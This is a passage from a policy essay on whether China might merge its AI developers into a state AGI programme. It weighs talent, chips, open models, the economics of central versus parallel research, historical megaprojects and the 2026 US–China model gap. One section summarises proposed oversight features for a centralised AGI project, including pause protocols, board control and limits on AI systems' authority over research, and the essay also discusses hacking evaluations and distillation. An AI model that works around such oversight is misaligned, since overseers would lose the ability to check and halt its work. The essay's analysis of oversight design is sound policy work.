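According to Yu, about half of the world's leading AI researchers in 2025 were born in China. Many of them work elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that 47% of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there. Among the top 2%, 12% worked there. These figures are old, and the share working in China was rising quickly. DeepSeek also reached the frontier with mostly home-grown staff. Hoover Institution researchers traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad.

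Some prominent researchers have returned to China. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent the same year. State institutes can also attract well-known scientists: Song-Chun Zhu, who runs BIGAI, returned from the University of California in 2020. But Wu and Yao joined private companies that could offer high pay, plenty of chips and work that people would use. These few cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a state programme would have to match those conditions.

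A state programme's main attraction for researchers would be its chips. If it held most of the country's supply, anyone who wanted to train a very large model in China would have to join it. Some would also be proud to take part, as the scientists who built China's bomb were. Large bonuses could also help, as they did in attracting engineers to the secret lithography project in Shenzhen.

But researchers in a secret programme could not publish, so they could not build a reputation outside it. A state takeover would probably also stop DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing, which could make its staff rich if they own shares. Travel limits may already be affecting career choices. Business Standard suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the limits to apply.

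How much this mattered would depend on how long the programme lasted. For two or three years, Beijing could rely on the people it already had and stop them from leaving. Over ten years, it would depend on today's students, who can still leave, and on Chinese researchers in California. Those researchers would have to be willing to return to a country they might not be allowed to leave again.

### What closing the models would cost

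A secret programme could hardly keep publishing its best models, and that would hurt the companies that supplied its staff. DeepSeek has won customers in the United States and elsewhere with capable, low-priced models, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, and it is using part of its new funding to develop more open models. A foreign bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its customers' data to China, but few would use a closed model that ran on a Chinese government computer.

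Open models also save China chips, because foreigners who download them run them on their own. If a Chinese company wanted to keep those users after closing its models, it would have to serve them from data centres it doesn't have. It would also lose the free work of outside programmers, who find faults in open models, adapt them to different chips and publish improvements that the developer can copy.

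The state could reduce these losses by keeping only the newest model secret and releasing older ones. But American companies would soon surpass the older models, and a programme that took nearly all the chips would leave few for training models to give away. Secrecy would have a benefit, since openness lets American laboratories study Chinese methods freely. A leadership that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably think that losing customers mattered little by comparison.

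### Safety and power under one project

The most detailed design for a central AGI project is for an American one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed experts on AI safety and asked how such a project could avoid a catastrophe. She takes no position on whether it should exist. In her scenario, Washington might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She proposes seven safety features:

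1. Information escalation: technical teams report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff can also challenge safety decisions through a protected channel.
2. Pause protocols: any member of the technical staff can have a training run stopped at once, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people. The team has to show that a model is safe before it goes on to the next stage.
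3. Board oversight: a board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can forbid the project to train a larger model or to use a new one internally.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks whether the project is following its own rules, and a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division: a body independent of the developers follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of a model or a threat of war.
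6. A verification project: researchers outside the secret core develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, perhaps with controls inside the chips.
7. An automated research plan: the board limits how much authority AI systems have over research and how far they may speed it up, so that people can keep checking the work.

The main safety argument for centralisation is that it would end the race between domestic companies. A laboratory that pauses over a dangerous result today may lose its lead to a less careful one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. But the race with the United States would continue. China would most likely start a programme because it feared losing that race, and the fear would weigh on every decision to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that several scientists on the Manhattan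 Project later blamed its haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. She also admits that nobody yet knows how to prove that a very advanced model is safe, so a project that followed her rules would have to accept delays.

Some of these features would suit China well. The Party could stop every large training run in the country with one order, and no company would sue. Others depend on institutions that China doesn't have. The proposed board gets its independence from an act of Congress, and the auditors could be modelled on American inspectors general, who report to Congress as well as to their agencies. It is hard to imagine a panel of Chinese scientists overruling the Politburo, or a junior engineer halting a project on which a senior official had staked his career, even if the rules allowed it.

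Security would improve in some ways. One guarded site is easier to defend than half a dozen companies, and a programme that kept its models secret could not accidentally release a dangerous one publicly. But a spy who got into that site could take everything of value at once. A mistake would also be more serious. Chinese laboratories now use somewhat different methods, and anyone can download many of their models and look for faults. With a single secret model, a flaw that its own developers missed would probably remain.

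Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her paper, although she wants the project to plan for a coup by insiders. For China, this omits a large part of the problem, because the people who would legitimately control the programme already face no elections, independent courts or free press. They still depend on millions of officials, police officers and engineers, who can delay carrying out their decisions. A government with AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would need far fewer of those people.

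## One central programme against many competing developers

The scenario's fifth premise is that a state programme would get at least as far as the competing developers it replaced, assuming the private laboratories joined it and their researchers did good work there. Economists have studied closely related questions for about eighty years, first for whole economies and later for research, and their answers depend a good deal on what "central" means.

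### Four kinds of centralisation

An effort can be central in four respects, and most real systems are central in only some of them.

- Ownership: one body owns the laboratories.
- Research direction: one body chooses which methods to try.
- Compute: one body decides who uses the chips.
- Information: everyone's results, including the failures, go to one place.

China's three big telecoms operators are all state-owned, but each develops its own AI models. A national supercomputing centre allocates machine time centrally to projects devised by scientists elsewhere. Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou has mixed ownership. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba set it up together, according to American Affairs. Computing vouchers from Chinese cities typically cover 30% to 60% of a company's rental costs, but the company still decides what to train.

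The Manhattan Project was less centralised than its reputation suggests. The US Army chose the methods and received all the results, but private companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran major plants. Most staff knew only their own part of the work, so information reached the project's leaders but seldom passed between teams.

Many arguments for centralisation support only one of the four kinds. If training runs become too expensive for any one company, that is a reason to pool compute, but it doesn't follow that one committee should choose the method.

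### What one programme could do better

The argument from scale is that no single company will be able to pay for the training runs that AGI needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a frontier run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. He thought almost no company could afford the total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and he proposed a joint project of the United States, its allies and industry. He assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if it didn't. His other assumption, that companies can't raise the money, now looks wrong in the United States, where the four biggest spenders planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026 alone. It is more plausible in China, though Chinese companies are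 shorter of chips than of money.

One programme could also avoid duplicated work. If five companies train nearly the same model on nearly the same text, four of the runs add little knowledge. This assumes that the companies are doing the same thing. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, an economics paper, offers some support for that assumption, pointing out that rival researchers often know the same problems and methods because much scientific knowledge is public. But two runs that look alike to an official may differ in a detail that later proves important, and repeating work also helps catch mistakes.

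A stronger argument for a central programme is that it could share results, especially failures. A company that spends three months on a method that doesn't work has little reason to tell its rivals, who may then waste three months on it too. The managers of a single programme could tell all its researchers at once if they chose to, but secret programmes usually restrict what their staff can tell each other, as the lithography project in Shenzhen does. Chinese laboratories already publish many of their methods and release model weights, so a closed programme might spread fewer results than the companies do now.

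Finally, a state can wait longer than most investors. It could pay for ten years of work on a method with no product to sell, provided that the leadership stayed interested and officials didn't need visible results before their next promotion. Some private owners are patient too. Liang Wenfeng, for example, has enough control of DeepSeek to ignore impatient shareholders. A state's patience can also keep bad projects going.

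### Knowledge that doesn't reach the centre

The classic argument against central planning is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs consists of short-lived local facts, such as which machine is idle or which worker has an unused skill. A planner can't get these facts from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter. He concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and its users economise, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

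AI laboratories are full of local knowledge. An engineer may know that one batch of chips fails under a heavy load, or that part of a dataset is mostly duplicates, and neither fact is likely to reach a ministry. But Hayek was writing about whole economies with many competing ends. A programme with one goal has much less to coordinate, and half-formed research ideas have no market price. He also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that someone still has to choose them.

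Song-Chun Zhu of BIGAI and the founders of China's AI model companies disagree about how to reach AGI, so officials who chose one of them to lead a programme would largely be choosing its method. They would have to make that choice without knowing enough to judge between the candidates.

### Several paths at once

In the 1950s, economists at RAND studied how the US Air Force developed weapons and found the process too centralised (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). One of them, Richard Nelson, concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that running several projects side by side is worthwhile when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

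He later illustrated this with a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and there is a 40% chance that its design is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it can pick a good one if there is one. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, added a slower option that Nelson had left out, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and starts again if the design is poor.

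| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with an expensive design. Trying three designs at once is best if each month of delay costs $1 million, but trying one at a time is cheapest if there is no hurry. Scherer found that the more valuable success is, the more approaches are worth funding. A government that thought it was in a race to AGI would therefore have a strong reason to fund several.

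AGI meets Nelson's first two conditions. It meets the third only if cheap experiments predict the results of expensive ones. Developers test ideas on small models first, but some methods that fail on a small model may work on a large one. Testing such a method would require a prototype that costs nearly as much as the finished system.

The argument for trying several methods also doesn't require several owners. One director could fund several, and RAND's work suggested that the gains fall off quickly after three or four. However, *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) argues that bureaucracy in a centralised economy may reduce the number of parallel projects, particularly the most uncertain ones.

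### Projects that nobody stops

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist governments kept rescuing state companies that lost money. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to avoid losses.

*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) explains why even a sensible funder would keep paying for weak projects. Suppose a weak project costs 1 billion yuan to start and another 1 billion to finish, and will bring in 1.5 billion. The funder wouldn't start it knowing this, but discovers the weakness only after spending the first billion. Stopping then would lose the whole billion, while finishing would reduce the total loss to half a billion, so the funder pays again. Because researchers know this will happen, even those with weak projects apply for money.

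In the model, having several funders solves the problem, so long as none of them can pay for the whole project. The first funder would have to bring in a second and give it part of the return. The first would then have less reason to supervise the work carefully, the project's prospects would get worse, and the second might refuse to invest. The researchers foresee this and don't apply.

A state that can't trust itself to stop bad projects tries to use committees and expert reviews to screen them out before they start. Maskin and Xu think this works well when the basic science is already known, as in aerospace, and badly when it is new, as in Soviet computing. They also relay the argument that Beijing had handed much of its fiscal authority to local governments even before the reforms of the late 1970s, and that those governments had too little money to keep rescuing failing companies. A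 centrally funded AGI programme would remove that constraint.

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint (The Ending)* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2004) concludes that the problem can arise in any economic system, not just a socialist one. A rich American company can also keep a failing project alive for years. A shortage of chips might even help a central programme stop failing projects. In another model that Maskin and Xu describe, a bank abandons a bad project when it has better ones to fund. Similarly, a director with many promising experiments waiting would have a reason to take chips away from a failing one, but he could do so only if his staff told him it was failing.

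### A thought experiment

Suppose there are five independent approaches to AGI, and five developers each try a different one with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. If a central programme put all the money into a single approach, the extra funding would have to raise that approach's chance of success from 20% to more than 67% to beat the five developers.

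Now suppose that an approach has no chance of success unless it receives a minimum amount of funding. The total budget is 100 units, so each of the five developers has 20. A central programme has all 100 and funds as many approaches as it can afford, each still with a 20% chance of success.

| Minimum cost of one approach | Approaches the pooled budget can fund | Chance of success, pooled | Chance of success, five separate developers |
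|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 59% | 0% |
| 33 | 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 2 | 36% | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 20% | 0% |

Once the minimum exceeds 20, a central programme becomes the better option, because its single approach has a 20% chance of success while the five developers have none.

Independence between approaches matters as much as the minimum cost. Suppose all five approaches depend on language models continuing to improve with scale. If there is a 50% chance that they do, and each approach then has a 40% chance of success, each still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%, compared with 67% if the approaches were independent, because all five fail if the models stop improving with scale.

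Chips also differ from money because they can be reused after a failed training run. Suppose each of five approaches has a 20% chance of success and needs either one year on all the country's chips or five years on a fifth of them. Five developers working separately would all finish after five years, with a 67% chance that at least one had succeeded. Pooling the chips and trying the approaches one at a time would give the same chance after five years, but also a 20% chance of success after one year and 49% after three. Researchers could also learn from each failure, which Scherer found strengthens the case for trying approaches in sequence. In practice, training doesn't speed up in exact proportion to the number of chips, and new ideas take time.

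The pool loses its advantage if the programme won't give up its first approach, because it then stays at 20% however long it continues. So the case for pooling chips depends largely on whether the programme can abandon a method that a senior official has publicly supported.

Nobody knows the minimum computing power needed to build AGI. Pooling would give ByteDance, probably the largest owner, roughly two to four times the computing power it has inside China. This would determine whether ByteDance could build AGI only if the minimum were more than the company could obtain alone but within reach of the pool. Suppose the minimum is between one and 1,000 times what ByteDance could obtain alone, with each doubling equally likely. The chance that the pool would be enough is then only 10% to 20%. A smaller laboratory such as DeepSeek would gain a larger multiple from pooling. The thousandfold range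 is invented, but it illustrates how small a fourfold increase is compared with the uncertainty. The computing power used in the largest training runs has also been growing by about that much each year.

On current evidence, AGI looks more like the case of five approaches than the case where only the pooled budget is enough. Several companies have come close to the frontier on separate budgets, so a single company could afford to get this far. But their approaches are far from independent. American Affairs describes a consensus in the United States that AGI will come from scaling language models. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu share that view, while other Chinese researchers expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. To improve its overall odds, the state might do better to fund the less popular approaches than to merge companies that already agree.

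### Four historical cases

| Effort | Goal | Cost | What others had already shown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (1942–1945) | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | About $2 billion at the time | The physics of fission | Two working designs in 1945 |
| Soviet atomic bomb (1945–1949) | A bomb as soon as possible | No reliable total, but several hundred thousand workers, many of them prisoners | A working bomb, with design details from spies | First test in August 1949 |
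| Soviet copies of IBM computers (from the late 1960s) | A family of machines that could run IBM's software | No reliable total | A product already on sale | Mass production, but years behind IBM |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982–1992) | Computers that could reason | About 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million | No such machine | Working prototypes with few users |

The Manhattan Project was the only atomic bomb effort to succeed during the Second World War (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). Its leaders pursued several methods at once, although people often cite the project as proof of what a single concentrated effort can do. A bomb needed either plutonium or the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody knew the best way to produce enough of either. In May 1942 the responsible committee compared four methods, found no clear favourite and recommended pursuing all of them as fast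 as possible, Gosling writes. Scherer counts five approaches at that time, each expected to cost about $100 million, and says that four went into production.

The favoured methods of enriching uranium changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two most promising. The Manhattan Project cancelled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later, and the Army stopped supporting the research in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. So a central programme can stop a failing project. The centrifuge later proved to be an excellent method, and Scherer notes that poorer countries came to prefer it, but the Army was right to drop it because it needed a method that would work before the war ended.

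General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put two other ways of enriching uranium into production, according to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*. One used magnets and the other pushed gas through porous barriers. The project later added a third plant, which used heat. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* says that the three plants were meant to operate simultaneously. In the end each did part of the enrichment, with partly enriched uranium passing from one plant to another. Lenfle concludes that managers can combine methods or add new ones along the way, as well as choose between them, a lesson that Nelson's theory had missed. Three rival companies, each with its own patented method, would have found that much harder.

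The Manhattan Project had advantages that an AGI programme would lack. Physicists had published the main facts about fission before it began. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025) goes further and credits its success to decades of open science, not three years of concentrated effort. Well over 600,000 people worked on the project, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*. It also had the resources to build several industrial plants at once. China could hardly do the same with very large training runs, since it has enough AI chips for only one or two at a time.

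After Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of the Soviet bomb programme, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov leading the science. Its scientists had less to discover because spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were working on their own, better design, but the leadership wanted the one that had already worked. The Soviets tested a close copy of it in 1949 and a lighter, more powerful design of their own two years later.

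The stolen design didn't supply the uranium, which was one of the programme's worst bottlenecks until new mines opened in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. If China stole an American model, as it does in *AI 2027*, it would likewise still need the chips to use the model widely or train a successor.

Copying worked much less well for Soviet computers. In the 1960s several Soviet institutes built machines that couldn't run each other's programs. Late in the decade the government decided to standardise on a family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. It had sensible reasons, since standardising would end the duplication and give Soviet users access to a huge body of existing software. But the first machines appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had launched the System/360's successor. The Soviet bloc made large numbers of them but never caught up, and several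 promising Soviet designs lost support.

Qian and Xu use their theory of how committees choose research projects to explain why centralised economies did so badly in computing but not in the nuclear and aerospace industries. The theory fits the later decades better than the early ones. It predicts that committees should have done worst in the early 1950s, when computer science was newest, but Soviet engineers built some of Europe's fastest machines in those years. Centralised economies fell further behind later, as success came to depend more on mass production, reliable parts and software. The theory explains only part of that growing gap, because it deals with the choice of research projects.

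Japan's trade ministry tried to lead rather than copy with its Fifth Generation project. The project brought researchers from eight electronics companies into one institute and chose a single approach, in which specialised parallel computers would reason by applying rules of logic. The institute built the machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted the specialised ones. The ministry's mistake was choosing the method too early. The soft budget problem was not the main cause, because the ministry did not keep the project going indefinitely. However, the goal may simply have been out of reach, since competing companies elsewhere didn't build reasoning machines in the 1980s either.

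### Catching up and leading

The same ministry had done better a few years earlier. From 1976 to 1980 it helped five Japanese companies develop techniques for making advanced memory chips, to keep up with IBM. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world memory market. Economists disagree about how much credit the project deserves, but it had a known target and its methods were close to those already in use.

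Most of the arguments against a central programme are weaker when a government is catching up. It already knows which of the five approaches in the thought experiment succeeded, so it can put all its money into that one without giving up much. It also knows roughly what the work will cost, and its committees can judge proposals against an existing system. In AI, a follower can also read the leader's papers and train its own models on the leader's outputs.

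Whether catching up is worth the cost depends on how valuable a late success would be. The Soviet bomb came four years after the American one and still gave Moscow a deterrent, which was most of what it wanted. A computer that is several years out of date, however, is worth much less than a new one. Building AGI second would still be valuable, as it was with the bomb, if the country could then defend itself and enjoy most of the economic benefits. It would be worth much less if the first country used its AGI to improve the next system faster than anyone else could follow.

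A Chinese programme would have its best chance while it was following American laboratories. If it drew level, it would have to start choosing between untested methods, after years of rewarding staff for matching someone else's results. It might also have closed the teams that were working on alternatives. Soviet weapons scientists managed this change, and by the mid-1950s they had built hydrogen bombs of their own design. But both superpowers also opened a second weapons laboratory, the United States at Livermore in 1952 and the Soviet Union in the Urals in 1955, partly to compete with the first. China could create similar competition within an AGI programme by giving two or three teams their own budgets and letting them choose their own methods, though each team would then have fewer chips.

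## How Chinese and American development compare in 2026

China has more companies trying to build leading AI models than the United States does. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American "frontier champions" and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. People who contrast a planned East with a free West therefore wrongly assume that the United States has more competitors, and they tend to underrate how much the American government now does.

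Few of China's dozens of AI developers are close to the frontier. A visitor to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 reported for Asia Society that the number of models on show had fallen dramatically from more than 100 a year earlier. But no single company dominates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, noted in late 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier.

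### Two mixed systems

Chinese companies choose what to build, but they depend on officials for much of what they need. City governments offer AI companies office space, a limited amount of computing power and, often most usefully, access to local leaders, according to Asia Society. Those leaders' careers depend on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so they favour companies that hire people and sell things. Central and local governments also want shares in start-ups. Companies that plan to sell abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers, and the government has to bargain with them because it does not fully control the AI industry.

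The Chinese government may soon interfere more with what companies publish. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the government was considering export controls on the most advanced Chinese models. But the heads of several laboratories told a visitor from Asia Society that nobody had pressed them to keep their models closed. Perhaps officials had not told them yet, or disagreed among themselves, or had narrower restrictions in mind.

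In the United States, a few companies decide what to train and pay for it themselves, but the government is involved at many points. In August 2025 it took a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, probably a larger share than the Chinese state holds in DeepSeek. The Commerce Department controls who may buy advanced chips, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in other countries. CAISI tests versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with some safeguards switched off, to find out all they can do. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to do the same in China, but Asia Society found little public evidence that it can demand early access to the models of companies such as Alibaba.

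The US government also has a large AI project, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) describes a plan to put decades of scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experimental facilities on one platform. Technology companies are to help run a cycle in which AI and experiments inform each other, aimed at breakthroughs in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission is a state project that uses government supercomputers, but it fails two of the four tests for a state-led AGI programme because its goal is scientific discovery and companies keep the country's main AI chips.

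Li, who directs an institute at a Chinese state think tank, rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. He argues that the Manhattan Project concentrated on a single engineering breakthrough, whereas AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, in directions nobody can predict. He thinks backers of a central platform probably underestimate how decentralised innovation is, and he doubts that agencies, universities and companies will share their most valuable data. These objections would apply equally to a central programme in Beijing. Li's argument is mild evidence that some people close to the Chinese government see the weaknesses of such a programme, though he was writing for foreign readers about a rival's project and had reason to play that project down.

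On 29 September 2026, Trump and the chiefs of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but the framework reportedly excludes open ones. Washington oversees the companies more closely than it did a year ago, but it does not choose what they train. By that standard the United States, like China, is on the industrial policy rung of the ladder.

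Europe and Britain have far less AI development of their own for governments to direct. The best-known European developer, Mistral in Paris, is well behind the leaders, and Britain's strongest laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Their governments are paying for shared computing power instead. In 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Isambard-AI, Britain's flagship public AI computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, whereas Huawei's centre at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Britain has more influence through its AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the few public bodies able to test the most capable models thoroughly.

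### How far apart the best models are

Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese one is now. Epoch AI calculates this from its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does a newer index described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines hacking with software, science and mathematics. CAISI also tested a DeepSeek model earlier that year.

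Others compare scores directly. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports the scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter method |
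| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months, hacking only |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, hacking only |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Best Chinese models | 6% lower score |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

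Some of these compare open models with closed ones, but the best open models are mostly Chinese, so the results are a fair guide to China's position.

Epoch's method makes the lag of open models look shorter. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of reruns with resampled data. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other, so the score difference fits a lag of six months or more better than a lag of four.

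AISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

The gap between Chinese and American models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of difficult science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. Both scores were close to the maximum, so there was little room for a gap. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap of "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) therefore doesn't show that China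 is close on every kind of work.

The launch of Kimi K3 in July produced the strongest claims of parity. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in the evaluation company Arena's ranking for designing web pages and other visible parts of software. Soon afterwards, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking ability. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never gained full control in 41 attempts to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

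Chinese models probably lag American ones by around six months overall in late 2026, and measurements differ on whether the gap is shrinking. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that a lag in months shows only when an American model first reached the same level, not how far ahead the best American model is now. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model scored 60.

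### What a lag in released models leaves out

The gap in research could be larger than the gap in released models. Epoch notes that leading American companies don't always release their best models, and outsiders can't test the unreleased ones. Open models also do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post acknowledges that its data are imperfect and that some outside companies run open models badly, which would make the gap look too large.

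Distillation of American models is another reason to suspect a larger gap in research. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much easier than working out how to make a model produce such answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits its own changes to the model's architecture.

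Distillation would help most with post-training, the later stage when a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. According to Qian, SemiAnalysis expects this stage to take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation also explains why Kimi K3 was so uneven. A distilled model should be good at whatever its developers asked the original model about and weaker elsewhere. But a company that cared more about web design than hacking would get a similar result without distillation.

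Better evidence may come in 2027, because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Zhipu's next flagship model is behind schedule, partly for this reason. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses the computers it rents abroad. If Chinese models fell much further behind, it would be hard to separate the effect of the distillation crackdown from that of the new American chip rule, since both are affecting the companies at once.

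The gap in research could also be smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies work with far less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5. The model slightly outscored Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used roughly 86 times as much computing power. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount for its ability, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored a little higher than Kimi K2.5, came out five months earlier and used about 11 times as much computing power. The American figures are speculative, and some of Moonshot's efficiency may come from distillation or from starting later. But if even half of it came from better methods, Moonshot's researchers are not six months behind in ideas.

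### Adoption across the economy

Beijing has put most of its AI policy effort into getting people and companies to use AI, through the AI+ targets, but China isn't clearly ahead of the United States in adoption. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, which would be more than a quarter of China's population if they were all in China. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week, spread over most of the world. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). China's target of 90% by 2030 can't be compared with that figure because it covers intelligent devices and AI agents.

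The American lead is much clearer in revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Asia Society's visitor found that Chinese users pay for AI video but spend little on text, and that Chinese laboratories increasingly rely on customers abroad. Low revenue doesn't prove low use, because many Chinese models are free or very cheap.

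The low prices are winning customers in the United States too. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most of the sites worked fully, but building one cost $48.99 with Anthropic's model and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model, although its founder said he would use Anthropic's if cost were no problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

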